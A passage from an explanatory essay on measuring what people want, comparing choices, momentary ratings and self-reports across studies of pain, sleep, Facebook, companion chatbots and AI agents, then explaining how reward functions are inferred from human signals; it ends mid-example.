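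The evidence that the better memory brought patients back is weaker. Over about five years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the standard group had another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for patients' history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor had found. Patients' memories do seem to matter, because 64% of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the least bad of the eight experiences returned, against 45% of those who ranked it worst.

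Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that doctors who add painful minutes without telling the patient fail to respect the patient's autonomy, even if the patient benefits from returning for later screening. He also cites a 2022 meta-analysis in which the peak mattered more than the end, so improving pain relief at the worst moment might work better and wouldn't require deception.

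A hedonist who cares about every minute should prefer reports made in the moment to memories, but the faulty memories may be more useful for predicting whether a patient will return.

### How far apart the points on a scale are

Suppose everyone in group A answers 2 on a three-point happiness scale. In group B, half answer 1 and half answer 3. Both groups' scores average 2, but concluding that the groups are equally happy on average assumes the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 2 to 3.

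| What the three answers are worth | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |

All three rows keep the answers in the same order, and the order is all we can be sure of. The gap between the groups depends on the size g_k of each step and on the share of each group who answered above point k:

average of B − average of A = Σ g_k (B_k − A_k)

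All of A and half of B are above 1, while none of A and half of B are above 2. B's average minus A's is therefore −0.5g₁ + 0.5g₂, where g₁ is the step from 1 to 2 and g₂ is the step from 2 to 3, so which group leads depends on which step is larger. If B had the larger share above both 1 and 2, B would lead whatever the size of the steps.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show that even this safe case requires an assumption. People who all answer "pretty happy" may differ in how happy they are, and a survey with three answers can't show by how much. Economists often fill the gap by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. But a bell curve is only one way to space out the same ranking. If we stretch the top of the scale by replacing each value x with e^x, the logarithm of a group's average becomes:

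μ + σ²/2

A group with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 now scores 1.5. A group with a lower mean of 0.5 but a standard deviation of 1.5 scores 1.625, so it ranks higher. Stretching the bottom of the scale instead penalises the group with more variation. Bond and Lang conclude that the ranking is secure under these methods only if both groups have exactly the same variance.

Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and could reverse the standard results in all of them with transformations they considered plausible. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, a companion paper of empirical results, lists the topics, including the dip in happiness in middle age, the effects of marriage and disability, and the claim that richer countries don't become happier as they grow.

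The usual reply is that a result can be reversible in principle without being in much danger. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that we should ask how close people's answers come to equal steps, since nobody needs them to be exactly equal. That requires a measure of unevenness, which Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, supply by comparing the standard deviation of the steps with the largest it could be:

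C = SD(steps) / maximum SD(steps)

C is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. For the spacing 1, 2, 5 it is 0.5. To find realistic values, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then asked them to place the eleven numbers along a line to show how they had understood the scale. The sliders started in random places, so leaving them alone wouldn't produce equal spacing. Among those who passed the comprehension and attention checks, about 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and the average C was 0.17.

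They describe this as mild, but on a scale from 0 to 10, where the average step is one point, a C of 0.17 means the steps have a standard deviation of about half a point. People may have invented a spacing because the task demanded one, but a check that didn't ask about spacing gave a similar result. Participants rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, and the average heights at each rating implied a C of 0.14.

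Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals. If any spacing is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign. With a C of 0.15 to 0.20, the figure falls to about 25%. Most of these estimates concern background variables and do not appear in the papers. Among the results the papers discussed, almost none that were significant at the 5% level could change sign under a realistic spacing, though results that only just reached significance could easily lose it.

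Comparisons of effect size were much less reliable. Unemployment lowers reported well-being and income raises it under most spacings of the answer scale, but the amount of income needed to make up for a lost job varies a lot even under realistic spacings. A government can therefore be fairly confident from these surveys that unemployment lowers well-being, but should be much less confident about how much money would compensate for it, which it often needs to know when choosing between policies.

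### One person's 7 and another's

Comparing two people's answers requires more than equal steps within each person's scale. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* adds that each number must mean the same thing for different people and at different times. Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected the assumption that groups convert happiness into answers in the same way.

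In 2023 Daniel Benjamin and his co-authors proposed measuring these differences with calibration questions, which ask everyone to rate something that is the same for all of them. Suppose Anna and Ben rate how dark two grey circles are from 0 to 100, and the correct answers are 20 and 80. Anna says 20 and 80, while Ben says 40 and 70. If Ben shifts and compresses every scale in this way, we can write:

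Ben's answer = 30 + 0.5 × true level

When both of them rate their life satisfaction at 65, Anna's 65 stands, but Ben's becomes (65 − 30) / 0.5 = 70.

This correction assumes that Ben uses the scale the same way for satisfaction as for shades of grey. Some people may be cautious with numbers in general, while others may avoid high ratings only for their own lives because they think high ratings sound boastful. Calibration questions can describe a fictional person's life, which is closer to the subject than a circle is. But respondents may disagree about how good that life is, and a researcher could mistake the disagreement for a difference in how they use the scale.

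Benjamin and his co-authors found substantial differences in how people used scales, some of them linked to demographic characteristics. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the unevenness of people's steps had little to do with who they were. Both findings can be true, because someone like Ben can use a compressed scale whose steps are all the same size. If habits like his are equally common in two groups, they largely cancel out when the groups' averages are compared. They are more of a problem in comparisons between countries, where norms about boasting or complaining may differ.

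### Adaptation

Suppose a man rates his life 8 out of 10, then loses the use of his legs and rates it 4. Two years later he rates it 7. His life may have improved, with new friends and work he enjoys. Or he may have lowered his standards and now give a 7 to a life he would once have rated 4.

Dialysis patients with kidney failure report normal life satisfaction, yet patients have also said they would give up half their remaining years to have normal kidneys again. The philosopher Daniel Haybron discusses this in a handbook chapter, which a commenter quotes below Griffes's essay. He suspects that the patients still care about the same things but have lowered their standards for a satisfactory life.

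Other evidence points to a real recovery, at least in mood. In 2005 Jason Riis and his colleagues gave dialysis patients and similar healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to rate their mood over a week. The two groups reported similar moods. Patients may judge their lives as a whole by lower standards, but that doesn't easily explain this result, because the prompts asked how people felt at that moment. Perhaps the patients' moods had recovered while they still badly wanted things mood doesn't capture, such as the freedom to travel without planning around a machine. They may also have overestimated how much happier new kidneys would make them.

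Researchers sometimes test whether people have started to rate on a different scale by asking them to rate their old lives again. If the injured man now gives his old life a 10 instead of the 8 he gave it at the time, he is probably using a more generous scale, though he may instead have forgotten what was wrong with his old life.

Some needs remain unmet even when a person's mood recovers fully. A cheerful patient without working kidneys will usually die within weeks if dialysis stops. Amartya Sen argued that people who have lived with deprivation for a long time may learn to take pleasure in very little. A government that relied only on their reports could end up giving the most deprived people the least help.

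### Audience, order and incentives

People also adjust their answers depending on who is asking. In 2008 Frauke Kreuter and her colleagues compared University of Maryland graduates' answers about their time there with university records. Graduates were more likely to admit embarrassing facts, such as bad grades, on a web form than to a telephone interviewer. Answering in private reduces this problem but can't prevent self-deception.

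Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones by bringing something to mind. Angus Deaton found in 2012 that Americans rated their lives much lower when Gallup had just asked them about politics. The politics questions lowered ratings more than the worst months of the financial crisis did. An analyst who didn't know that Gallup had changed the order of its questions might have concluded that the country had suffered a disaster. Randomising the order would reveal the problem, but it wouldn't show which order produced the more accurate answers.

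Respondents may also change their answers to get a result they want. A patient who wants to be seen sooner can call a pain of 5 an 8. A customer with nothing to lose may give a car salesman full marks after he says that any lower score will cost him his bonus. Users who rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs-up can do the same if they know how the company uses the ratings.

People have little reason to think carefully about an answer that changes nothing, and they may have a reason to exaggerate when it affects something they care about. The random-offer procedure rewards honest answers about an app because the experimenter can carry out the deal with one person at a time. A ministry can't do that with a road, so residents who expect other people to pay for it can safely overstate what it would be worth to them.

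### Reasons, plans and objectives not yet acted on

For some purposes there is no good alternative to asking. A company's records may show that a woman resigned in May, but only she can say whether she left because her manager bullied her or because her father needed care. The company should respond differently in each case.

People's explanations of their own choices can be wrong. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly handed over the other photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch. Many explained the choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the face in their hand had. The reasons people give are probably more reliable for a decision they have thought about for months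 than for a quick choice between strangers' faces.

People can also report what they intend to do. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review found that intentions explained on average 28% of the variation in people's later behaviour. That makes them far better than guessing, but people still often fail to do what they intended. An unfulfilled intention can still show what someone wanted. If a man has told his doctor every year that he intends to stop smoking, his cigarette purchases alone would give a misleading picture of his objectives.

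Self-report can also reveal objectives that people have not yet had a chance to act on. A couple may hope to have children in five years, and a healthy woman of sixty may want to die at home rather than in hospital. Neither wish need affect how they spend their money or time now. The couple's later behaviour might reveal their wish. But by the time the woman's wish matters, she may be unconscious, and her family will know about it only if someone asked her or she told them.

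## Studies that measured the same people in more than one way

A survey and a set of purchase records may conflict only because they cover different people. Researchers can rule that out by measuring the same people in several ways, as they have in studies of pain, jobs, social media, sleep, chatbots and gambles.

### Cold water

Kahneman and colleagues asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The students did the same with the other hand, but then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C. Some did the longer trial first. Throughout both trials, they turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. The average fell by 2.7 points during the extra 30 seconds, so for most students the water hurt less by the end, but still hurt.

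The students then had to choose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 picked the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. One student said that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. The students also tended to say that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and only about half of them said that it had lasted longer.

The gentler ending appears to explain the result, as the peak-end rule predicts. Among the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly. The dial doesn't seem to have caused the preference, because 24 of 37 people chose the long trial when the researchers repeated the experiment without it.

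The students' choices agreed with their memories, and both conflicted with the ratings they gave at the time. The students had little except memory to choose by, so their choices are not independent evidence against those ratings.

If the aim is to suffer less, the ratings from the dial are the better measure. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake, and they doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. A memory of cold water isn't worth much, and none of the students said they were accepting a little more pain in return for a better one, though someone could defend their choice that way.

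The reply is stronger in a hospital, where a bad memory might keep a patient from coming back. Most patients would probably refuse extra minutes of pain if a doctor described them in advance, yet many might choose the longer procedure after experiencing both. We normally give more weight to a choice made from experience, but this choice relies on a faulty memory. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should count.

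### Choice and expected happiness

People may choose something even though they expect it to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, students at Cornell University and a representative sample of American adults. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed 6. The researchers asked people which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied.

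The two answers matched 83% of the time, though two coin tosses would match half the time. The rate varied a lot by topic, as these figures for the Cornell students show. The figures exclude students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Choice | Answers matched | Most common mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | None stood out |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% would save the money but expected the visit to make them happier |
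| Sleep or income | 75% | 23% would take the income but expected more sleep to make them happier |
| Selective or sociable college | 75% | 22% would pick the selective one but expected to be happier at the other |
| Interesting or practical career | 62% | 35% would pick the practical one but expected the other to make them happier |

The researchers included the choice between an apple and an orange to check their method, because they could think of little besides enjoyment that would make anyone prefer one to the other. In the other scenarios, the mismatches were mostly in the same direction. In all seven that offered a choice between money and something else, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier.

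People may have had good reasons for this. The Cornell students also predicted how each option would affect other parts of life, and their choices depended partly on purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Their own predicted happiness was still the best single predictor of what they chose. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests that scientists who call such choices mistakes may be misreading what people want. A student who picks the practical career to support her parents isn't confused about her own happiness, but she may have overestimated how much the money would help them. The survey can't detect that error because it contains only predictions.

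The survey also used hypothetical choices, and answering both questions on one form may have made people's answers more consistent. The researchers still found the main results when they asked each question to a different group.

A second study used a real decision, American medical students' ranking of the hospitals where they would like to train. A national matching programme uses the rankings to assign students to posts lasting several years, and its procedure gives them no reason to misreport their preferences. In *Can marginal rates of substitution be inferred from happiness data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) surveyed 561 students shortly after they had submitted their rankings. The students predicted how happy and satisfied they would be in each post, and rated features such as its prestige.

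The researchers could then compare the trade-offs implied by the two rankings. Suppose, for illustration, that each ranking depends on prestige P and free time F:

score = aP + bF

The ratio a/b is how much free time a student would give up for one more point of prestige. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3 in the students' choices, a point of prestige is worth two points of free time. If both weights are 0.3 in their expected happiness, it is worth only one.

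The trade-offs implied by people's choices differed substantially from those implied by their expected well-being. Life satisfaction and the ladder from worst to best possible life matched the choices more closely than happiness did. Life satisfaction also matched the Denver patients' choices best in the 2012 survey, where the two favoured opposite options in only 11% of answers. These results suggest that people's choices are closer to a judgement of their whole life than to a forecast of their feelings. A government that used happiness surveys to work out how much income people would give up for a shorter commute could therefore arrive at a trade-off that its citizens wouldn't choose.

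The difference between revealed preference and self-report may matter less for ranking people from worst off to best off. In *'Fair' Welfare Comparisons with Heterogeneous Tastes*, Akay, Bargain and Jara (2019) used 4,549 yearly observations of single people in Britain. They estimated how these people valued income against leisure, both from the hours people worked and from their reported satisfaction with their income and free time, and used each estimate to rank everyone's welfare. The two rankings correlated at 0.92, and for 77% of the observations the difference in rank was not statistically significant.

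The two rankings agree partly because both use the same person's income and hours. Imprecise estimates can also keep a difference from reaching statistical significance. When the team used satisfaction with life as a whole instead, the correlation fell to 0.69.

Where the measures still differed, men tended to work too much and women too little, judged by their satisfaction. Akay and colleagues can't tell how far this reflects bad choices, aims other than satisfaction, or constraints such as expensive childcare. Which measure to trust depends on the explanation. If a mother works ten hours a week because she can't find a nursery place, her hours reveal very little about how much she values leisure, and her reported satisfaction is better evidence.

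### The price of leaving Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow compared the price people put on using Facebook with what happened after some of them stopped. Shortly before the 2018 American elections, they asked 2,743 users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median was $100 and the average about $180. The researchers then paid a random group of those who had asked for less than $102, about 61% of the sample, to deactivate their accounts.

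Self-reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations among people who left Facebook, compared with those who stayed. If well-being follows a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. If the price measured how much worse off people would be without Facebook, those who left should have been worse off before counting the payment. They gained about an hour a day and spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news. Weeks later they were still using Facebook less than those who stayed, and they asked for somewhat less money to leave again.

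The measures conflict partly because they cover different things. A woman who uses Facebook to follow local politics might demand $100 to leave because she would miss the news, even if the news makes her miserable. The price was also for leaving while her friends stayed. Students in a later experiment demanded payment to quit apps alone but would have paid to have everyone quit the same apps.

But some people probably misjudged what leaving Facebook would be like. The best evidence is that they asked for less money to leave after they had tried it, since by then they had recent experience of both options. They still wanted to be paid, so experience didn't persuade most of them that Facebook was worthless.

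The well-being reports are better evidence of how people felt during those four weeks. They are weak evidence about people who demanded more than $102 to leave, because the experiment excluded those people and they may have had the most to lose. Those who did leave knew they had left and were paid for it, and the improvement was small enough that their expectations or the payment could account for some of it.

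### Sleep

In 2008, Diane Lauderdale and her colleagues compared how long about 670 middle-aged adults in Chicago said they slept with how long wrist recorders showed they slept. People reported an average of 6.8 hours a night, while the recorders showed 6. The correlation between the two measures was 0.47, so they shared only about 22% of their variance.

People who slept less overestimated their sleep by more. The researchers estimated that someone who slept 5 hours would report about 6.2, and someone who slept 7 would report about 7.4. A doctor who relied on patients' answers would therefore fail to identify many of those who sleep least. Some people may have reported their time in bed instead of their time asleep, and a typical night is hard to estimate when nights vary.

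People with insomnia tend to err in the other direction. In 1976 Mary Carskadon and her colleagues recorded the brain activity of 122 people with chronic insomnia overnight. Most of them underestimated how long they slept and overestimated how long they took to fall asleep. The brain recordings matter here because a wrist device usually counts lying still as sleep, so it could make patients who lie awake without moving appear to be exaggerating.

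Patients who feel awake when standard recordings show them asleep may be reporting something that the recordings miss. Aurélie Stephan, Francesca Siclari and their colleagues woke 20 good sleepers and 10 people who often felt awake while asleep, 787 times in all, and asked how deeply they had been sleeping (2021). Both groups reported lighter sleep when their brains had shown more fast activity during non-REM sleep. In those who often felt awake, this activity was more widespread and continued into REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. They may have been accurately reporting a kind of sleep that felt like being awake.

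Feeling badly rested also has its own effects. In 2018 Dimitri Gavriloff and his colleagues gave 63 people with insomnia false feedback about their sleep, supposedly from a wrist recorder. Those told they had slept badly felt sleepier and less alert during the day than those told they had slept well. Learning that a brain recording showed seven hours of sleep will do little to help a patient who sees a doctor about daytime tiredness.

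A sleep recorder is more useful for finding a need that the patient can't feel. In 2009 Alexandros Vgontzas and his colleagues compared blood pressure with a night's sleep recorded in the laboratory in 1,741 adults in Pennsylvania. The link between insomnia and high blood pressure was strongest in people who also slept less than five hours, and was not statistically significant in those who slept more than six. The study can't show that short sleep caused the high blood pressure, but it suggests that a complaint of insomnia alone is a poor guide to physical harm. A sensible doctor would use the patient's account to decide whether treatment is working and the recorder to look for dangerously short sleep.

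### Four weeks with a chatbot

Most people are new to chatbots that behave like friends, so their first reactions may not last. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to such a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the same language model by adding a fixed adjustment to its internal activity, in different strengths and directions. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and avoided doing so. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions, and asked half to discuss personal matters and half to debate British policy.

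The measures changed at different rates. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. They rated both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

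As the weeks went on, people became sadder when each week's conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress. On a 100-point scale, this distress was 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose by about 2 points a week on average across all versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so it may reflect their reaction to saying goodbye as much as growing attachment.

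The questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being showed no benefit from the relationship-seeking versions. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a sizeable average benefit or harm over the month is unlikely. People felt slightly better just after talking to these versions than after the colder ones, but that effect faded too.

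Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's ratings were rising or falling, to see whether wanting and liking had diverged within individuals. They measured wanting by separation distress and liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

In 23% of people, wanting the chatbot rose while liking it fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. But wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two trends were unrelated, we would expect about 28% (0.682 × 0.411) to show this combination. The actual 23% is lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together. The method also counts any change, however small, as a rise or a fall.

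The comparison between versions is more informative because they were randomly assigned. The researchers estimate that one additional person developed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate was one additional person for every 11 when they compared people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version to people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

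Almost all the evidence for wanting comes from questionnaires. The measure of separation distress was agreement with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Robinson and Berridge's "wanting" is a pull that people may be unaware of, which is different from sadness at a goodbye. Someone can be sad when a holiday ends without any urge to book another. Return visits wouldn't have been a better measure of wanting in this study, because participants were paid to come back.

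The researchers therefore added a test of behaviour at the end, telling people that the servers would shut down and letting them either leave at once or stay to say goodbye. Staying took time and earned no extra money, but 44% stayed. They reported much more separation distress than those who left (66 points versus 36), so the answers and the behaviour agreed to some extent. After a month, people were also about twice as likely to say goodbye as those in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, though people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

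However, the test didn't support the questionnaires on the main comparison. People said goodbye to relationship-seeking versions no more often overall than to relationship-avoiding ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. 16% of those people felt more negative towards it afterwards. Some may have stayed out of politeness or curiosity, or because they hoped it would finally be friendly.

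Of these measures, the health scales are the most likely to show whether the chatbot did people lasting good, and early ratings of how engaging it was are a poor substitute. To better test whether people wanted to use the chatbot, researchers could stop paying them and count how many came back, or measure how much they would pay to continue. Even then, four weeks of short conversations in a general sample would be weak evidence about a lonely person who talks to a companion app for three hours every night.

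### Past choices against written instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways for people to tell an AI agent what they want, in a study of 267 American adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new, similar choices. One agent saw only the person's first 13 choices and another saw only the instructions. Both used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to predict the new choices, and participants' bonuses could depend on either agent's picks.

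The agent given past choices was right 74% of the time, the agent given written instructions 71%, and an agent that knew nothing about the person 65%. The gap between the first two is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. An agent given just two well-chosen past choices did as well as the one given written instructions.

Written instructions could have worked almost as well, since an agent that followed instructions Claude wrote from the same 13 choices was right 73% of the time. People's own instructions were about one-sixth as long as Claude's and mentioned the expected value of a lottery less often. The main problem therefore seems to be that people find it hard to describe how they choose.

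Ellis and Huang scored both agents against what people later chose, which favours relying on past choices. If someone makes the same mistake in both rounds, an agent that copies the mistake is marked right, while one that follows instructions to avoid it is marked wrong.

This could matter for one group in particular. Suppose a woman prefers a certain prize M to an 80% chance of a larger prize H. She then prefers a 20% chance of H to a 25% chance of M. The second pair is the first with every chance cut to a quarter, so the standard theory of choice under risk, expected utility, doesn't allow both preferences:

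if u(M) > 0.8 × u(H), then 0.25 × u(M) > 0.2 × u(H)

Predictions based on the instructions were least accurate for people who often made choices like these. Each additional inconsistency of this type was associated with a fall in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the instructions and 2.6 for past choices. Perhaps these people have complicated preferences that are hard to put into words. But if the woman would change her mind after seeing the arithmetic, an agent that reproduces her inconsistency isn't serving her well.

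The scoring would be fairer if people also saw both agents' picks, without knowing which agent made which, and said after some thought which set they would rather have. Asking them only to choose an agent isn't enough. When participants did this and the two agents differed in accuracy, only 56% chose the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

When a person gives an agent both their past choices and their instructions, the agent has to decide which to follow if they conflict. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Two people with the same past choices and instructions could therefore get different lotteries, depending on which model they used.

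### When the methods agree

It seems reasonable to expect choices, feelings and words to agree when an outcome is familiar, immediate and private (it doesn't depend on other people), and when there is little temptation. The table tests this, with the job and fruit questions as separate cases. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Familiar | Immediate | Private | Low temptation | Did the readings agree? |
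|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost always |
| Career | No | No | No | Yes | 62% of the time |
| Leaving Facebook | Staying yes, leaving no | No | No | No | No |
| Chatbot | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | At first, but less over time |
| Lotteries | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The two agents made the same prediction 75% of the time |
| Cold water | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
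| Hours of sleep | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only loosely |

The first five cases fit fairly well, but the cold-water and sleep cases do not. The students in the cold-water case had felt both trials a few minutes earlier, nobody else was affected, and nothing tempted them to keep a hand in the water. People sleep every night, yet most can't say accurately how long they sleep.

In both cases, people had to sum up something they couldn't take in at a single moment. The students had to combine up to 90 seconds of changing discomfort, and the sleepers were unconscious for most of what they were asked about. Someone eating an apple, by contrast, can tell straight away whether they like it. So the methods may also depend on people being able to notice the outcome as it happens, without adding much up afterwards.

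With that condition, the pattern fits all seven cases, but it is easy to make a rule fit by adding a condition after seeing the results. A proper test would use new cases. If the rule is right, people's choices between two sips of juice should match the ratings they give at the time much better than their choices between two hour-long concerts do.

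## How a reward function is inferred from human signals

A developer who wants to train a system on what people choose or say has to turn each signal into evidence about a reward function, which nobody can observe directly. The usual way is to ask how likely someone would be to produce the signal if they wanted one thing, and how likely if they wanted another. The ratio of these probabilities updates the odds:

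new odds = old odds × P(signal | wants A) / P(signal | wants B)

If people who enjoy a film are twice as likely to finish it as people who don't, a finished viewing doubles the odds that the viewer enjoyed it. That ratio has to come from a model of how people behave. If the model is wrong, recording more viewings can make a developer more confident in the wrong answer.

### The standard choice model

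Most researchers assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when more is at stake. In the standard model, the probability that someone picks option c is proportional to the exponential of its utility u(c) multiplied by a number β:

P(c) = exp(β × u(c)) / Σ exp(β × u(c′))

The sum covers every option the person could have chosen. When β is 0, people choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always choose the best option. People who choose in this way are "Boltzmann-rational", a term borrowed from physics. With only two options, the formula depends on the difference between their utilities:

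P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If β is 2, someone picks the better option 55% of the time when it is better by 0.1, 88% when it is better by 1, and 99.8% when it is better by 3.

Choices alone can't separate β from the size of the utilities, because the formula only uses their product. A careful person with a weak preference and a careless person with a strong one can behave identically. This doesn't matter when ranking only one person's options. More seriously, the model treats mistakes as random noise around the best option, while many human mistakes go in the same direction every time.

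### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward function that would make them behave well. They thought a reward function could often describe behaviour much more briefly than a list of actions. A driver makes thousands of small steering movements, but a few goals, such as arriving soon and staying in lane, might explain most of them and would still apply on an unfamiliar road.

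The method treats life as a series of states, such as positions on a road. In each state the person takes an action, which leads to a new state with some probability. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. Rewards that arrive later count for less, by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The simplest version of the method looks for a reward function under which no other policy would have earned a higher total than the observed behaviour. But a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, since every policy then earns the same. Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later researchers mostly replaced this rule with versions of the exponential model, which allow for mistakes in the behaviour.

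Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the method has two uses. An engineer can use it to make a car imitate a good driver, and the inferred motives don't have to be the driver's real ones as long as the car drives well. Someone else might use it to learn what the driver actually wants, which makes it roughly a version of revealed preference for long sequences of choices.

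### Comparisons, corrections and commands

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that many other signals fit the same formula. For each signal, a developer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and a "grounding" that translates each option into something the robot might do. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores the robot's behaviour, not a person's shove or sentence.

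| Signal | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two paths the robot could take | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot's arm | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switching off | Press the button or leave it | Stopping there, or finishing the planned path |
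| Instruction | Everything they could have said | Any path that obeys the words |

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person is shown two paths to the far door and prefers the one that goes around the rug, their choice is evidence that they want to protect the rug, but not that they want the robot to reach the door. If the person instead demonstrates the task by walking around the rug to the door, that is evidence of both, because they could have walked somewhere else.

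What a person's choice means depends on the options they rejected. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have told it to stop. Jeon and colleagues also cite evidence that people praise a robot for doing better than they expected and punish it for doing worse. A thumbs-up may therefore mean "better than I expected" rather than "good".

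Because every signal has a probability under each reward function, a developer can combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative signal at first, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning. Multiplying is only correct if the signals are independent once the reward function is known. The developer also has to guess correctly which options the person had. A robot that sees a cook use a blunt knife might infer that he likes it, when he only used it because the others were in the dishwasher. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that a wrong guess about the options can push the inference towards the opposite of what the person wants.

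A survey answer fits this form fairly well, since the respondent picks from a printed list. The grounding is harder, because the developer has to know what this respondent means by a 7. The developer also has to know what the respondent hopes to achieve by answering, since a patient may exaggerate to be seen sooner. *MAVRL* (2026) presents a method for learning from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together, with a separate model of the person for each kind of signal.

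A physical sign doesn't fit a model of choice, because nobody chooses their heart rate from a list of alternatives. A developer can still use Bayes' rule, but needs to know how often the sign occurs in each state, like the error rates of the stress detector, and how good or bad each state is for the person. Laboratory work can supply the error rates, but not the value of each state. Skin conductance rises about as much in happiness as in anger, so a reward function based on it alone could reward a system for making people angry.

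### Five nights of scrolling

The late-night scroller shows how much depends on the model. Suppose a developer starts by thinking it equally likely that she prefers scrolling or prefers sleep, and that her preferred option has a utility 1 higher than the other. With β = 2, someone who prefers scrolling would scroll on 88% of nights, and someone who prefers sleep would do so on 12%. One night of scrolling multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and five nights in a row give

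(0.88 / 0.12)⁵ = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 to 1

in favour of scrolling (the exact value comes from the unrounded percentages). In the morning she says, "I want to sleep earlier." Suppose that someone who prefers scrolling would say this with probability 0.3, perhaps because it sounds responsible, and someone who prefers sleep with probability 0.8. The odds fall to about 8,300 to 1, so the developer is still almost certain that she prefers scrolling.

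But the model rules out, almost by assumption, a person who prefers sleep and regularly fails to act on it. If people who prefer sleep lapse on 70% of nights, the same evidence gives

(0.88 / 0.70)⁵ × (0.3 / 0.8) ≈ 1.18 to 1

or a probability of about 54% that she prefers scrolling. The table shows the result for other lapse rates.

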